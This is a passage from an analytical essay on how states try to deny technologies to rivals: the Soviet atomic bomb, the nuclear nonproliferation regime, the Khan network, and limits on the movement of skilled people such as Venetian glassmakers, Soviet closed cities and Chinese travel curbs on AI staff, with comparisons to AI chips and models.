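Other evidence suggests a larger effect. The 1949 bomb closely copied the American one, and Soviet designers did not test a bomb of their own design until 1951. Copying may therefore have saved them around two years, although without a design to copy they would probably have worked on their own sooner.

The German uranium may have mattered as much. According to Oleynikov, Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that it saved a year, but Chernyshev, citing the same conversation, puts the saving at "several years". Oleynikov himself estimates that all German resources together saved up to five years, but he appears to rely partly on poor American forecasts that a Soviet bomb would take ten years.

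These time savings can't simply be added together, because a project short of both uranium and knowledge can work on the two problems at once, and its finish date depends on the slower one. None of these accounts suggests that the Soviet Union would have failed without spies. If the two-year estimate is right, perfect security would have extended the monopoly from four years to about six.

### Forecasts of how long the monopoly would last

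American officials disagreed about how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, expected it within three or four years, while Groves told a government committee that it would take twenty. The committee talked to industrialists and settled on a lead of three to ten years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* gave the experts' range as four to twenty years. The official intelligence estimate of July 1948, as later described by the CIA, put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953.

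| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947–1948 |
| Groves | May 1945 | 1965 |
| Government committee on atomic policy | June 1945 | 1948–1955 |
| Experts advising Stimson | September 1945 | 1949–1965 |
| Joint intelligence estimate | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
| **Actual test** | | **August 1949** |

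Bush and Conant's forecast was about a year too early if counted from 1944, and almost exactly right if counted from the first American test. Groves was wrong by sixteen years, and in 1948 he was still writing that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skilled labour and scientists to repeat what the Manhattan Project had done.

The intelligence agencies had much more recent information than Bush and Conant, but their central forecast of 1953 was wrong by nearly four years. They knew the program was large. By 1947 the Americans and British had traced shipments of uranium ore, and of purified calcium for making uranium metal, to Riehl's factory. But they didn't know how far the work had got. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* admits that the project's exact status could not be determined, and mentions Soviet leaders' alarm in 1947 at its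 slow progress. A report repeated the 1953 date five days before the test. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* says that CIA analysts repeated it three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced that the monopoly was over.

### Proposals to enforce the monopoly by force

If the holder of a technology cannot keep a challenger from learning it, the holder can threaten the challenger or attack before the challenger succeeds. James Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July 1945, hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets more manageable in negotiations. Groves went further in a January 1946 memorandum, writing that a realistic America would let only firm and fully trusted allies have atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before that country became a threat.

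The idea also had supporters outside the army. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. Churchill, then leader of the opposition, privately told the American ambassador in 1948 that the West should order Soviet forces out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to destroy Soviet cities if they refused. In *The United Nations and the Bomb* (1946), a radio discussion, the chemist Harold Urey listed three possible responses to the bomb, which were an immediate attack, international control and doing nothing. He thought the last was the most likely.

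An attack would have been difficult to carry out. Chernyshev puts the American stockpile at 11 bombs in 1946, 32 in 1947 and 110 in 1948, and American figures declassified later are lower, at 9, 13 and 50. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

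A smaller strike on the bomb program would have required targets, which the Americans did not have. The shipments of calcium showed that the Soviet Union was trying to build a large reactor, but Lowenhaupt gives its location only as "somewhere". A president who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953, as the forecasts predicted, also had little reason to start a war in 1948.

Political objections were at least as serious. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, and a surprise attack on a recent ally would have been hard to justify to the public or to European governments whose countries might become the battlefield. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, calling it a weapon of dictators. Lesser threats also had little effect. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, and lifted the blockade the next year after an airlift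 had supplied the city.

After August 1949 an attack carried a growing risk of atomic retaliation. The United States tried to stay ahead by developing the hydrogen bomb, and by the 1960s it was working with the Soviet Union to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

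## Limiting a weapon to a few states: the nuclear nonproliferation regime

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, but the bomb did not spread to every country that could build one. The two superpowers came to share an interest in keeping it from others. With Britain, France and China, they formed a denial oligopoly, a group of rivals that jointly keep everyone else from acquiring a technology they all have.

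Rivalry makes it hard for the states that hold a weapon to cooperate in keeping it from others, because any one of them can gain by arming an ally or selling the weapon while the rest share the danger. Cooperation closes an important source of leaks, since a challenger refused by one state can't simply turn to another. The nuclear powers cooperate through the nonproliferation regime, a mixture of treaties, inspections, export rules, alliances and threats.

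### The treaty and its inspectors

Governments concluded the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Ireland and other countries had called for such a treaty since the 1950s, but according to Gibbons (2021) the superpowers began drafting it only in the mid-1960s. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967, and forbids them to help anyone else get one. Every other member promises to accept inspections and never to seek nuclear weapons. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

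The treaty originally had a term of 25 years. *A subtle call to greatness* recounts how the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states in 1995 and secured an indefinite extension without conditions. The division into two classes of state therefore has no end date. Any member can still leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

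The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that its inspectors' job is to detect military work early enough for governments to stop it. The inspectors themselves cannot prevent a country from building a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb program while they were checking its declared sites. A supplementary agreement now gives them wider access in countries that choose to accept it. Iran signed the agreement in 2003 but never ratified it.

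### Export rules, guarantees and force

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which goods to sell only under safeguards and which not to sell at all. Montgomery notes that governments tightened export controls again after they discovered Iraq's program and the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan.

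These rules matter because exporters compete. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that the spread of the bomb depends on suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the powerful states that try to block sales. Without a cartel, more suppliers enter the market and competition increases. Blocking sales can also push a buyer toward another route to the bomb. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enriching uranium because the United States had pressed other countries not to help it extract plutonium.

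The United States also promises to defend its allies, which gives them less reason to want a bomb. The historian Hal Brands, in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, wonders how much of the effect in West Germany and South Korea came from this promise rather than from the American troops stationed there. Threatening to withdraw a guarantee can be a form of denial, though the guarantee itself is not. In the mid-1970s American officials warned South Korea that its nuclear plans endangered the whole relationship, and Seoul cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Washington has used sanctions and other pressure against both allies and adversaries, but Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, argue that its nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective.

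When pressure fails, some governments turn to sabotage or bombing. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. Sabotage and air strikes do not remove what a country's engineers know, and Iraq began a secret centrifuge program six years after losing Osirak.

The attacker also has to act on incomplete information. Bas and Coe model a state that can't fully observe a rival's nuclear program and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. In their model, luck can lead to either a surprise bomb or a war against a program that was far from producing one. The 2003 invasion of Iraq resembles the second outcome, since the invaders found no active nuclear program.

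### Who has the bomb, and who could

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them Russian or American. According to Carlson (2022), South Africa also built nuclear weapons.

| State | First test | Standing under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China | 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960, 1964 | Recognised nuclear-weapon states |
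| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| South Africa | None | Dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

No new state has acquired the bomb since 2006. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have it in the 1970s, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record impressive by historical standards. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that forty or more countries knew how to build a bomb. The nuclear oligopoly has stayed small, but that does not prove that its controls are the reason.

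### Whether supply controls still work

The hardest part of building a bomb is still making the fissile material. Most states that enrich uranium now use the gas centrifuge, a hollow cylinder that spins so fast that heavier uranium atoms collect near the wall. One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so a plant links many together in stages. A centrifuge plant still needs far fewer stages than the gaseous-diffusion plants that the Americans and Soviets built in the 1940s.

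Centrifuge technology leaked out of the Soviet nuclear program through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war who had helped make the centrifuge reliable there. After his release in 1956, American agents intercepted him, and he eventually agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist who had advised the US State Department, argues that technology controls can no longer stop states from copying the centrifuge. In Kemp (2014), *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he examines the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied 21 programs, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, and found that the technical barrier had disappeared during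 the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with very few technical and human resources.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of a small centrifuge plant with the wartime plant at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge plant employed about 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it would have cost perhaps $20 million.

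These figures cover only enrichment, but that is the main bottleneck in a weapons program. They also explain why inspections have become harder. A small plant uses little power and releases almost no gas, so inspectors would have trouble finding one unless they already knew where to look. Wood and colleagues calculate that even a declared plant, sized to fuel one commercial reactor, could instead produce enough material for dozens of bombs a year, and it might switch before other governments could respond.

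By contrast, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit foreign purchases. Iraq's program floundered until disaffected German engineers helped it. Kemp's cases include Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries but never built a bomb. Their success with centrifuges doesn't show that a poorer country under embargo would do as well. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research program, and says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not.

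### How the Khan network slowed its customers

Montgomery responds to worries about spreading technology by arguing that diffusion, or access, is only the first of his four stages, and that a program can stall at any of them. Export controls and sabotage can limit diffusion. A country that adopts a technology may still fail to integrate it because of bad management or weak motivation. In the last stage, stabilization, other states react with measures such as arms control.

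He tests this on the Khan network, which should be one of the best examples of diffusion speeding up the spread of weapons. Khan used designs he had stolen from Urenco to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, then sold parts and drawings to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The plans Khan took were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Its rotor joined several tubes with flexible bellows, which made it difficult to build. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue this one, which helps explain why Pakistan took six years, compared with Kemp's average of two for simple designs. Iran and Libya inherited the same difficulties with even less industrial experience. Iran received its first drawings in 1987 but, according to Wood and colleagues, did not begin testing a complete group of 164 centrifuges until 2006.

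The network also exposed its customers, because they all needed the same parts and orders for those parts helped intelligence agencies recognise a centrifuge program. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and intercepted the ship carrying it. Libya agreed to dismantle its program, and the network soon collapsed. Knowledge of the shared design later helped those who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges.

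North Korea did better, choosing a superior Pakistani centrifuge model and probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first bomb, tested in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not hasten that test.

Montgomery calls the net result a success for nonproliferation, which is too generous as a general verdict because Pakistan got the bomb and Iran eventually enriched uranium close to weapons grade. His comparison of six years with two may also overstate the damage done by Khan's plans, since the countries that built simple machines may have had better engineers and factories. The comparison also supports part of Kemp's argument, because if the stolen plans delayed Pakistan by leading it to abandon an easier machine, export controls on advanced equipment would not have stopped it from building the easier one.

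Kemp is more convincing about what a competent and patient state could do, but Montgomery's evidence better describes what states seeking a quick route to the bomb did. Neither explains why so many competent states never tried to get the bomb.

### Collusion between rivals

Some scholars explain the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on other countries. Others see it as a bargain that most countries accepted because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the treaty needed both the superpowers' cartel and the wider bargain.

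Suppose that thirty countries could build a bomb and the superpowers have the resources to coerce only six of them (these numbers are invented). Five want a bomb whatever anyone else does, while the other twenty-five want one only if a neighbour gets it. The superpowers can prevent the bomb from spreading by stopping those five. If they let two or three succeed, the neighbours will start programs too, and there will soon be too many countries to coerce. Enforcement thus keeps the voluntary members in the regime, and their restraint keeps the number of countries to coerce small enough for enforcement to work.

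Enforcing the regime also takes both superpowers. If one punished a country for seeking the bomb while the other offered help, the country could change sides. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers agreed on it privately, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on particular states. They find support in archives and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of the bomb, which earlier studies had not found.

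The theory is less convincing about why collusion began. Coe and Vaynman say that each superpower at first saw advantages in letting some clients have nuclear weapons, then changed its mind after trouble with newly armed allies (France and China). The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in the same forum as Brands, thinks West Germany mattered more to Moscow. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's test in 1974. Nuti also argues that once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, Washington had to seek a more stable relationship.

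American enforcement was uneven too. When the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, it asked them not to test or reveal the weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it set aside its objections to Pakistan's program for a time because it needed Pakistan's help. Members of a denial oligopoly may make exceptions for useful partners even when they agree that outsiders should not have the technology.

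### Denial and restraint

Many countries stopped pursuing a bomb because they saw little use for one. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among those that explored the option without going much further, and says that Brazil and Argentina lacked a clear reason to continue. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister who said that building a bomb "would be stupid" because Brazil faced no threats. Kemp thinks most capable states are content knowing they could build one if they had to, and value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation.

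The effect of denial is clearer among states that kept trying. Ten are usually listed as having sought the bomb after 1968. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure, and Libya gave up its program in a deal. Attacks destroyed facilities in Iraq and Syria. Iran's program has been heavily damaged, but the outcome is not settled. Denial therefore played a part in all six cases without a bomb, but it failed in the other four.

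About forty countries are capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, and restraint probably explains most of the gap. Its effect can't be fully separated from that of outside prevention, because countries find restraint easier when they expect someone to stop their neighbours. American protection also made some countries feel safe enough to do without a bomb. If the nuclear powers had relied on export controls alone, more countries would probably have nuclear weapons. If most capable countries had wanted them as much as Pakistan did, it is hard to see how the nuclear powers could have stopped them.

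### Iran and the treaty in 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for twelve days. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

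The attacks removed much of Iran's known capacity, but inspectors lost track of its uranium. Their last estimate of the highly enriched stock, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that day. In a November 2026 report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA acknowledged that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant held nuclear material.

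If the missing uranium survived, Iran would need much less further enrichment to make bomb material than if it started with natural uranium, and Kemp's work suggests that the enrichment plant could be small. The missing uranium doesn't prove that Iran has a secret bomb program, and Iran denies seeking a weapon. Bombing has delayed any Iranian bomb by an unknown amount of time, and it has also led to the loss of inspections that would help others estimate the delay.

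The dispute also helped prevent agreement at the treaty's review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026. Members hold these conferences about every five years, and this was the third in a row without a consensus document, after 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iran's inspected facilities.

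The five recognised nuclear powers still cooperated to protect their own position. Flatoff and Kimball say they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, even though they disagreed about one another's arsenals. They were less united against outsiders. Chatham House reports that Russia pushed to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons, and that Russia, China and Iran blocked a smaller agreement on how to run future reviews. In 1985, by contrast, Washington and Moscow set aside their differences to reach consensus.

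The failed conference did not cancel any state's legal obligations, and Petrovics (2026) argues that nuclear cooperation still serves the strategic interests of the United States, Russia and China. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and the promise of disarmament now looks weaker to the states that gave up weapons in exchange for it. That endangers the voluntary part of the arrangement Coe and Vaynman describe, while Russian protection for North Korea weakens the coercive part.

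### Differences from AI

Nuclear weapons have no important civilian use, but civilian demand for nuclear fuel has made them harder to control. In the 1960s West Germany and the Netherlands developed uranium centrifuges commercially, without classifying the work, and the National Security Archive notes that Brazil had already bought some centrifuges. The same AI model can serve both businesses and armies, so banning it as dangerous would also take away a useful product.

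There is less reason to expect voluntary restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a country without enemies may see no use for a bomb but can earn money from AI in peacetime. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, far more countries might want the technology whatever their neighbours did, and the countries that already had it might find that policing them took more effort than it was worth.

AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Khan's customers spent years trying to turn drawings into working machines, and every bomb needs its own fissile material, but a stolen AI model can run immediately on suitable chips. The chips are more comparable to enriched uranium than the models are, which is why many proposals for AI treaties focus on them.

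AI's continuing progress may give its holders an advantage that nuclear states lacked. Kemp observes that the technology needed for a bomb has stayed the same while countries' industrial abilities have grown. A 1960s centrifuge can still make bomb material, but a challenger that matches last year's best AI model may remain behind.

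## Confining skilled people

Khan's customers had drawings and parts but lacked much of the tacit knowledge they needed to use them. Engineers and technicians take this knowledge with them when they move, so a holder that has locked away its documents and machines can still lose a technology through its staff.

Skilled people are also harder to replace than equipment. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares German science departments that lost staff to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs. Losing a tenth of the staff reduced a department's research output about four times as much as losing a tenth of the buildings, and the damage from losing staff lasted for decades.

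### Bans on leaving: Venice and Britain

Venice ordered its glass furnaces moved to the island of Murano in 1291, mainly to reduce the risk of fire, but the island also made the glassmakers easier to watch. The city punished those who practised their craft abroad and gave privileges to those who stayed. A glassmaker's daughter, for example, could marry a nobleman without their children losing noble rank. A collection of statutes that later historians judged a forgery appears to be the source of the often repeated story that Venice imprisoned emigrants' relatives and then sent assassins.

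In 1665 Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's chief minister, recruited Murano mirror makers for a new royal factory in Paris. Venetian diplomats found them and offered pardons. Two of the workers died suddenly in 1667, which started rumours of poisoning, and most of the others soon went home. Venice still lost control of the technology, because French glassmakers learned to make good mirrors. France banned Venetian mirrors in 1672, and the Paris company supplied the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles. By the end of the 1680s the French were casting larger sheets of glass than Murano could blow.

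Britain tried to confine a much larger workforce. From 1718 its laws punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers. An artisan abroad who did not return within six months of an official warning could lose all property in Britain and the status of a British subject. Later acts also restricted machinery exports. A notice in The Gazette lists penalties for loading cotton, steel or iron machinery onto a ship bound for a foreign port, and the ban extended to parts, models and plans. Whoever brought the case could keep half the forfeited money.

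Samuel Slater got past these laws without carrying anything they covered. He had apprenticed for more than six years at a Derbyshire cotton mill run by a partner of Richard Arkwright, who developed the water-powered spinning frame. In 1789 he sailed for New York, reportedly passing as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown already owned spinning machines copied from Arkwright's, but nobody could make them run properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and they were producing yarn by the end of 1790.

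Skilled workers were harder to stop than machines because a port officer could find a machine in a crate but could not tell a spinner from a farmhand. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement, and found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable despite officials' ingenuity. In the 1830s, the mathematician Charles Babbage also complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the export ban had sacrificed the interests of domestic machine makers.

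In 1824, a parliamentary committee examined the bans on artisans emigrating and on exporting machinery. Hansard records Joseph Hume presenting its report to the House of Commons. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, William Huskisson and other followers of Adam Smith readily accepted that it was unjust to stop individuals from moving. Parliament repealed the emigration laws that year, which weakened the case for the machinery ban. In 1825, according to Hansard, one speaker saw no reason to keep machines at home when artisans could go abroad and do the same work there. The government switched to licensing machinery exports, and Parliament ended the remaining restrictions in 1843.

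### Soviet prison laboratories

The Soviet security police put arrested scientists and engineers to work in prison laboratories known as sharashkas. Prisoners there had better food than in the labour camps, as well as books and educated company, but they knew that the guards could send them back.

Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 on false charges of sabotage and espionage, then put him in charge of a team of imprisoned engineers in Moscow. The team designed a bomber, later called the Tu-2, that first flew in January 1941. The authorities released Tupolev that July, a month after Germany invaded.

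The success of the bomber Tupolev designed in prison shows that prisoners can do original work. But the same wave of arrests destroyed a lot of talent. The police shot two leaders of the country's main rocket institute in 1938. Their colleague Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space program, nearly died during months at a gold mine in Kolyma before he joined Tupolev's team. Stalin's police were looking for imaginary traitors more than they were guarding secrets, so the sharashkas, or prison laboratories, are poor evidence of what a careful government could achieve by confining its experts.

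### Closed nuclear cities

The Soviet government came to rely more on comfort to keep people in its nuclear program. In 1946 it chose the small town of Sarov for its first bomb design laboratory, surrounded the town with fences and guards, and removed it from maps. The town became known as Arzamas-16. Its residents had better housing and shops than most Soviet citizens, but in the early years they needed special permission to leave, even for a holiday. The country eventually had ten closed nuclear cities with roughly 700,000 inhabitants.

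No Western spy comparable to Klaus Fuchs is known to have worked at Arzamas-16, and the fence around the city kept the bomb designs in. But the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked there on the hydrogen bomb for 18 years, became a famous domestic opponent of the government, and his fame came partly from that work. In 1968 he wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. Copies circulated secretly at home and newspapers published it abroad, and the government removed him from secret work. It later cited the secrets he knew as a reason not to let him leave the country.

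Before the government released the German specialists who had worked on its nuclear program, it kept them away from secret work for a time so that their knowledge would go out of date. This failed with Gernot Zippe, whose centrifuge was still better than anything in the West when he left.

### The diploma tax

Ordinary Soviet citizens needed an exit permit to go abroad, and in August 1972 the government also began requiring educated people who wanted to emigrate to repay the cost of their higher education. A graduate of Moscow State University owed 12,200 roubles, nearly eight years of the average wage, and people with advanced degrees owed more. Most of those affected were Jews hoping to move to Israel.

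The fee lasted only a few months in practice. Members of the US Congress, led by Senator Henry Jackson, threatened to withhold trade benefits from communist countries that restricted emigration. In March 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told his colleagues to stop collecting the money. Congress still passed Jackson's amendment the following year.

The tax was poorly designed for protecting technology. It treated literature graduates and engineers alike, and supporters abroad could pay it. Exit permits were more precise because officials could refuse them to particular people who knew secrets. Officials kept refusing permits after they dropped the tax, and some scientists waited for years.

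### What moving scientists take with them

The best measurement of what scientists bring to a new country comes from Nazi Germany's dismissal of Jewish academics, which began in 1933. Many chemists went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Chemistry suits this method because chemists patent much of what they invent. After 1933, patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

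That comparison could mislead if the émigrés had chosen America because their fields were already about to grow there. Moser and colleagues repeated it using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not they moved to America. The Nazis had dismissed them for their ancestry, so American demand for their chemistry did not affect who was dismissed. The second comparison also showed a substantial increase.

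Data on individual inventors showed that the growth came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to these fields, not from greater productivity among American chemists already working in them. A single departure can therefore do more damage to a state trying to confine its experts than the loss of one person's output, because an expert who leaves can train others. But the émigré chemists could teach and publish openly. An expert who joined a secret weapons program would probably attract fewer people, and the study can't measure such cases because the work is often classified and rarely leads to patents.

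### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The closed cities depended on a state that could pay for them. After the Soviet Union broke up, inflation destroyed savings and many weapons scientists went unpaid for months. In late 1992, Russian officers stopped dozens of missile specialists who were about to fly from Moscow to North Korea. In 1996, Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second nuclear weapons laboratory, killed himself after struggling to pay his staff.

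Western governments responded by paying scientists to stay. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow, which opened in 1994 and gave weapons experts grants for civilian research. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists with relevant skills for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Scientists who had received Western grants were less willing.

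Far fewer people seem to have gone than this answer might suggest, though nobody has a full count. One of the few suspected cases is Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons laboratory employee who worked in Iran in the 1990s. International inspectors suspected that his expertise had helped Iran develop a detonation system, but he denied working on weapons. Most scientists who emigrated went to richer countries such as the United States, Germany and Israel. Grants, family ties, patriotism and border checks may all have helped prevent a larger leak, but it isn't clear from the evidence which mattered most.

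### The cost of confinement

A state that keeps its scientists at home also cuts them off from foreign colleagues. The First World War offers a test, because it abruptly separated scientists in the two warring camps. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign research published less in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. The losses were largest for those who had depended on the very best foreign work.

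Isolation from outsiders matters less to a holder that is far ahead in every part of a field, because it has little to learn from them. A follower that confines its people may fall further behind. The effect of confinement on motivation is harder to measure. Tupolev's engineers worked hard under threat, and many residents of the closed cities were proud of their work. Confinement is most likely to deter people who have not yet entered a restricted field and can still choose another field or another country.

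### Chinese travel limits on AI staff

China has moved from advice to formal controls in less than two years. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that in early 2025 the authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain executives to use in bargaining. A Reuters report of the same title (2025) adds that the founder of a major AI start-up cancelled a US trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions.

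Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, announced a move from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and that December the American company Meta said it was buying Manus. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese officials objected that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026 they summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. According to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. A month later, the state planning agency prohibited the sale in a one-line statement, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

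By May 2026 some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but officials now chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Travellers whose families have to stay behind have a strong reason to return.

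These accounts rely on anonymous officials and insiders, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the limits cover. China also has a published regulation on travel in and out of the country, which Premier Li Qiang signed in July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) presents it as partly a protection of travellers' rights. The text from the State Council (2026), China's cabinet, lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger the country's technological security. Officials need not tell them why if an explanation could affect national security.

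The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) point out that the regulation requires a violation, so the government may not use it to stop people merely because of their job or employer. The approvals Bloomberg describes seem to depend on a person's job or employer, so they probably rest on other powers or on informal pressure. The regulation took effect on 15 September. A political scientist quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) said outsiders would learn how far it reached only from actual cases. By 6 November, Timewell (2026), a company that publishes advice on such rules, had found no reported use of the regulation's technology clause.

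The limits may also drive people away. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may have to choose between China and a career abroad before the government considers them important. A researcher named Li, quoted in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects famous researchers and founders to keep finding ways to move, while students and mid-career engineers move less. Papers and open-weight models would still cross borders, but "the tacit layer", the know-how that isn't written down, would not.

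### American visa and nationality rules

Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to China's military. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, even inside the United States, US law treats this as an export to the employee's country and may require a licence. Since 2022 American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to help certain advanced chip factories in China.

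Some rules keep out people whom American companies want to hire. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the main skilled-worker visa. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) contrasts such obstacles with China's new visa for scientists and its generous research grants. Even so, according to the article, for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, there was only one researcher in China who had moved there from the United States.

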